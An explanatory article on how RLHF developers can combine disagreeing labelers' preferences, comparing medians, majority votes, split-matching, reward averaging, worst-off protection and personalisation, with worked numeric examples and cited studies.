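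The lemma is from the March 2025 version of the paper, which contains no experiments. The abstract of the version published at NeurIPS 2025, a machine learning conference, describes only theoretical results. In that abstract, Kleine Buening and colleagues still state that the method converges to the optimal policy as the numbers of labelers and samples increase, given suitable policy coverage, but they do not list a symmetry condition.

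### The same opinions on different axes

The coordinate-wise median also depends on how the developer describes the answers. Suppose the developer replaces detail, warmth and humour with three sums: warmth plus humour, detail plus humour, and detail plus warmth. The sums contain the same information as the original three. Detail, for example, is half of the second sum plus half of the third minus half of the first.

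| Labeler who values only | Weights on detail, warmth, humour | Weights on the three sums |
|---|---|---|
| Detail | 1, 0, 0 | −1/2, 1/2, 1/2 |
| Warmth | 0, 1, 0 | 1/2, −1/2, 1/2 |
| Humour | 0, 0, 1 | 1/2, 1/2, −1/2 |
| Median | 0, 0, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 |

Each labeler gives every answer the same score as before, but the median weights are no longer zero. Adding half of each sum gives detail plus warmth plus humour, so the model now raises all three, which is the best policy for everyone. Averaging the weights instead of taking their median gives the same combined reward under both descriptions.

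In a neural reward model, the features are the numbers in the last layer before the score. A developer can rotate that layer and rotate the weights to match without changing any score, so the network has no natural set of axes. Two developers with the same labelers and equivalent networks could therefore have different axes and get different medians.

The box assumption limits the choice of axes, because a region that is a box on one set of axes usually isn't a box on another. If detail, warmth and humour can each vary freely, the three sums cannot, since raising two sums restricts the third. In this example, the sums give the better policy, but the proof of honesty no longer holds for them.

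One alternative is the geometric median, the point with the smallest total straight-line distance to the labelers' weight vectors. For the three labelers it is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), the same as the average. It doesn't change when the developer rotates the axes, and a minority of corrupted vectors cannot move it arbitrarily far. But it does change if the developer rescales one feature, and the proof of strategyproofness does not apply to it because that proof treats each feature separately.

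A developer can avoid choosing axes by taking the median of the labelers' score differences for each pair of answers. Every labeler scores an answer with the features (1, 1, 1) one point above an answer with (0, 0, 0), so the median difference is 1. With an odd number of labelers and no ties, the sign of the median difference matches the majority vote on each pair, so majority cycles can return.

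## What does a median lose when the disagreement is genuine?

Suppose three of five labelers prefer answer A and two prefer answer B. If the prompt asks for the boiling point of ethanol and B gives the wrong figure, the two who chose B made a mistake, and outvoting them does them no harm because they would want the right figure too. If the prompt asks for a joke about religion, and A tells one while B declines, the two who chose B may find the joke offensive, and checking the facts would not change their minds. The median or majority label is A in both cases, but for the joke, training on that label teaches the model to give two people in five an answer they don't want.

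### Three roles for labelers

Coyne argues that the right aggregation rule depends on why the developer asks labelers at all, and describes three roles they can play.

In the extension model, labelers stand in for the designers, who have no time to judge every answer themselves. Asking labelers a question like "Which best fits company policy?" suggests this role. Designers can overrule any label they disagree with. Since the labelers are all trying to judge as the designers would, a developer can treat a 3–2 split as noise and keep the majority's answer. The same reasoning supports taking the median of graded labels.

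In the evidence model, labels give the designers a reason to change their minds. Condorcet's argument supports a majority vote among people who know the subject when the question is whether an answer is true. But if the designers want to know what a community finds offensive, they need to know how its opinions are divided. Rounding "60% accept this joke" to "acceptable" discards most of that information, so Coyne favours keeping the percentage.

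In the authority model, labelers decide how the model should behave, much as a small legislature would. Their authority comes from representing the population, so the developer needs a random or representative sample and must agree to follow its decisions. Legislatures usually settle disagreements by majority rule. Coyne notes that this gives the losing side a reason to comply, particularly when they have a chance of winning other votes. That reason is weak for a group that always loses, such as a 40% minority that is outvoted on every contested comparison. Coyne suggests that the evidence and authority models may therefore call for weighting labels by group.

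One dataset can involve several of these roles, and Coyne recommends dividing the task into separate questions, each with its own procedure. A developer could take a majority vote on whether the joke gets a religion's beliefs right and keep the full distribution of answers on whether it is acceptable.

### Three small gains and two large losses

Even when every label is honest, a majority can choose the answer that is worse overall. Suppose each labeler always picks the answer they prefer. If the model gives A instead of B, three people gain 1 point each and two lose 5 points each:

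total change = 3 × 1 − 2 × 5 = −7

Social welfare, the average over the five people, falls by 1.4 points. A still wins by majority vote, and also by the median, because the five changes are −5, −5, 1, 1 and 1, and their median is 1. The median is insensitive to distant values, which protects it from hostile labelers but also means that people who sincerely care a great deal get no extra weight.

Following the majority is most likely to lower welfare when the vote is close. In a 3–2 vote, it lowers welfare whenever the losers care more than 1.5 times as much as the winners. In a 4–1 vote, the loser has to care more than four times as much.

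In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) give an example with a larger majority. Nine people in ten prefer one answer by half a point, while the tenth finds it offensive and values it 10.5 points less than the alternative. On average, people value that answer 0.6 points less than the alternative, yet 56% of the labels favour it if people choose according to the Bradley-Terry model.

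Pooled labels carry some information about the strength of preferences, because people with weak preferences waver between answers. In this example, the majority picks the offensive answer only 62% of the time. In the five-person example, the same kind of wavering would give B 56% of the pooled labels. But binary labels can't show how strongly someone objects once they reject an answer every time.

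### Comparing one person's points with another's

The welfare calculation adds different people's points together, but the labels don't show that a point represents the same amount of welfare for each person. The two people who lose 5 points may use larger numbers for an ordinary dislike. If each of them really loses 1 point, A raises the total by 1 instead of lowering it by 7.

Fitting a reward function to each person's choices doesn't solve this problem. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the size of the fitted rewards reflects how consistently a person chooses. The rewards are therefore larger for someone who always picks the shorter answer without caring much than for someone who is torn over a question they find important.

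People can also easily exaggerate how strong their preferences are. If the developer averages reported gains and losses, the three people who prefer A can each claim to gain 4 points, which changes the total from −7 to 2. With a median, they have no reason to exaggerate if each wants the combined label to be close to their own.

In *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) try to use the strength of labelers' preferences while discouraging exaggeration. Labelers report a probability for each answer. Each labeler wants the combined probabilities to be close to their own, but also to avoid a cost that the developer attaches to the feedback. With suitable costs, each labeler does best by reporting honestly, and the result maximises social welfare. This works only if labelers weigh the result against the cost as the model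 assumes, and the welfare total still counts a unit of cost as equally important to each of them.

Refusing to compare how strongly people hold their preferences also involves an assumption. A majority vote is sure to pick the answer with higher welfare only if the majority cares, on average, at least as much as the minority.

### Five ways to settle one split

A developer who thinks the disagreement is genuine has several alternatives to the median. The table shows their results for the five-person example. It gives each person's benefit relative to a model that tosses a coin between the two answers, the same baseline that Wojtowicz and colleagues use.

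| Rule | How often the model gives A | Benefit to each of the three | Benefit to each of the two | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median or majority vote | 100% | 0.5 | −2.5 | −0.7 |
| Match the split | 60% | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.14 |
| Protect the worst-off | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average the rewards | 0% | −0.5 | 2.5 | 0.7 |
| Personalise | To the three only | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.3 |

### Matching the split

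Xiao and colleagues propose a preference-matching axiom for RLHF, under which the model should give each answer as often as people prefer it. After a 3–2 vote for answer A, the model would give A 60% of the time and the minority's answer 40% of the time.

If 60% of users prefer A and 40% prefer B, a model that gives the answers in those proportions would satisfy users less often than one that always gives A, even when everyone cares equally. A random user would get the answer they prefer 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time, rather than 60%. If the minority was mistaken, the model would give the wrong answer 40% of the time.

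Ordinary RLHF matches a split between two answers only for particular combinations of penalty weight and starting model. With three or more answers, it may not be able to match every vote.

Matching the split gives the same expected benefit as letting a randomly chosen person decide each query, which economists call a random dictatorship. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that its worst-case loss is unbounded, meaning that for any fraction of the best possible welfare, however small, some set of preferences leaves people with less. The worst cases arise when a few people feel strongly and a large majority mildly prefers the opposite. In the five-person example, matching the split gives an average benefit of −0.14, while always choosing B would give 0.7. This result is worse than the earlier 1/k limit because benefits measured against a coin toss can be negative.

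Real preferences were less extreme. Wojtowicz and colleagues used four datasets to estimate each person's feature weights from that person's own choices. They then compared a random dictatorship, in which everyone has the same chance of deciding, with the best possible single model.

| What people chose between | Average gap between majority and minority | Welfare lost |
|---|---|---|
| Patients waiting for a kidney | 66 percentage points | 15.7% |
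| Language-model answers | 60 points | 26.0% |
| Recipients of donated food | 52 points | 31.0% |
| Outcomes of trolley problems | 41 points | 41.8% |

The figures for language-model answers come from 2,387 labelers. A gap of 60 points means an 80–20 split. Losses were larger where people disagreed more, but Wojtowicz and colleagues describe them as limited.

They did not test a median or a majority vote, and either could do better or worse than a random dictatorship. If everyone cared equally about every query, a majority vote would lose no welfare, while a random dictatorship would still lose some by sometimes following the minority.

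The published figure limits how much a majority vote can lose. Let D be the share of queries on which the majority prefers the worse answer, with each query weighted by how much average welfare depends on it. A random dictatorship can at best break even on those queries, so it loses at least D. A majority vote loses 2D, because it gets the full harm there instead of the full benefit. The majority vote therefore loses at most twice as much as the random dictatorship, which means a vote among all 2,387 labelers would lose between 0% and 52%.

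Both figures depend on the estimated preferences, which predicted 74.5% of the labelers' choices on comparisons not used in the estimation. Consistent choices also count as strong preferences in these estimates.

### Averaging the rewards

Averaging each answer's reward over all labelers picks B in the five-person example. The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that, under certain conditions on rational choice, social welfare must be a weighted sum of individual welfare. His theorem supports rules of this kind, though it doesn't specify the weights.

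Shirali and colleagues give another argument for a weighted sum. Adding the same number to all of one person's rewards changes none of their choices, so it should not change the combined ranking. They prove that, under mild conditions, weighted sums are the only rules that meet this requirement among those that combine the rewards for each answer separately. In their example, three groups of equal size rate summaries of different lengths. The table extends this example with the median and the lowest reward.

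| Summary | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Average | Median | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 | 0 | 0 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 | 0 | 0 |

The medium summary has the highest median reward. If every reward in group 3 rises by 2, the medians become 2, 1 and 2, and the medium summary comes last, although nobody's choices have changed. Taking the median of score differences avoids this problem because the added 2 cancels out, so the medium summary still beats each of the others by 1 point.

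Shirali and colleagues criticise pooled labels for also favouring the medium summary, which no group likes strongly. Whether that is a fault depends on the developer's aim. Every group gets some value from the medium summary, while each of the other summaries is worth 4 points to one group and nothing to the rest.

The larger obstacle to averaging is that the labels may not show how strong each preference is. Suppose five labelers always choose the answer they prefer, and they pick A over B by 3–2. The vote is the same whether the three gain 1 from A and the other two lose 5, or the three gain 5 and the two lose 1. The average favours B in the first case and A in the second. Shirali and colleagues prove that the average-reward ranking can't be learned from binary labels without information about who labeled what, even when labelers' inconsistent choices reveal something about the strength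 of their preferences.

One version of the proof changes a population without changing its average preference. It starts with the five-person example, multiplies every preference by 100, and adds indifferent people until the original group makes up 1% of the total. On average, people still value B 1.4 points more than A, but the indifferent people choose at random, so A gets 50.1% of the labels. Swapping A and B in the original group makes the average favour A but reduces A's share to 49.9%. Larger multipliers bring both shares arbitrarily close to 50%, so no fixed number of labels can reliably distinguish the two populations.

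The theorem covers binary labels. Graded labels record how strong a preference is, but only up to the end of the scale and only if people use the grades in the same way.

Knowing which labels came from the same person helps to separate wavering from firm views. Suppose 60% of all labels favour A and each person judges the comparison twice. On average, 36% of people will pick A both times if everyone wavers equally, compared with 60% if everyone has a firm view. Shirali and colleagues train a model to predict such joint choices, using pairs of different comparisons labelled by the same person. They use its predictions to estimate how much preferences vary and to correct DPO, though the correction is approximate.

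An exact method needs a label from every group on every comparison, and it learns only from comparisons where all the groups agree. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the odds of a unanimous vote for A against a unanimous vote for B depend on the sum of the voters' preferences. For the five people in the example, the sum is −7, so a unanimous vote is about 1,100 times as likely to favour B. But the five agree only 1.9% of the time. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three groups, any loss that finds the right language model directly from the groups' labels must ignore every comparison on which they disagree.

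They tested this method on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with three simulated groups that preferred long, short and medium-length text. The reward model agreed with the true average reward on 93.9% of test comparisons, compared with 89.6% for ordinary training on anonymous labels. The ordinary method did well despite the impossibility result, which describes what can happen rather than what usually happens. The simulation redrew the labels on each comparison until the groups agreed, so the gain doesn't account for the data lost when votes are discarded.

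A developer can avoid discarding minority preferences by training a separate reward model for each group, averaging the scores, and using the averages to relabel the data. This requires more training and storage, and enough labels from each group to train its model.

### Protecting the worst-off

Another option is to maximise the benefit of whoever benefits least. In the five-person example, any departure from a coin toss harms one side, so the model gives each answer half the time. This lowers average benefit by 0.7 points compared with always giving B.

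This rule needs everyone's rewards to be measured from a common starting point. In the summary example, subtracting 10 from every reward in group 1 makes that group the worst-off whatever the model does, so the rule picks the long summary, group 1's favourite. Measuring benefits against a coin toss removes this problem, but the rule still has to compare how strong different people's preferences are.

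Wojtowicz and colleagues use a milder version, which maximises average welfare while keeping everyone above a chosen floor. The solution is a weighted average of rewards that gives more weight to people who would otherwise fall below the floor. The floor applies to each person's total over many queries, so a gain on one query can make up for a loss on another.

In the data on language-model answers, ordinary RLHF, random dictatorship, and even the model with the highest average welfare left some labelers worse off than a coin toss would have. A floor on each labeler's welfare prevented this, but average welfare fell as the floor rose. Most of that loss came from a small number of people whose preferences conflicted with the rest.

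Park and colleagues describe a family of rules for combining reward functions. Every rule in the family satisfies the same six axioms from social choice theory, so a developer who accepts all six still has to choose a rule and decide how much protection is right.

### Giving people different answers

Personalisation avoids the conflict by giving A to the people who prefer A and B to those who prefer B. In the five-person example, this raises the average benefit to 1.3, nearly twice the highest average possible with a single answer.

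The developer has to learn what each user prefers, often from few labels. Park and colleagues reduce the data needed by learning a small set of features from everyone's labels, then fitting only the weights on those features to each person. With 4,096 original features, 15 shared ones and 2,387 labelers, they estimate about 97,000 numbers instead of 9.8 million.

Each person must still supply enough comparisons to estimate their own 15 weights. Park and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no method can bring a personalised model's shortfall below a constant times √(k/n), where k is the number of shared features and n is the number of comparisons per person. Halving that limit takes four times as many comparisons from each person.

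A developer can use fewer resources by sorting people into clusters and training one model for each cluster. With more clusters, each model can match its members' preferences more closely but has fewer labels to train on. People within a cluster can still disagree, so the developer still needs a rule for combining their labels.

Personalisation also requires identifying the user. Shirali and colleagues add that a single model may be better where a shared standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste. For example, a model can leave out religious jokes for the two people who dislike them, but it should give the correct boiling point of ethanol even to a user who prefers a wrong answer.
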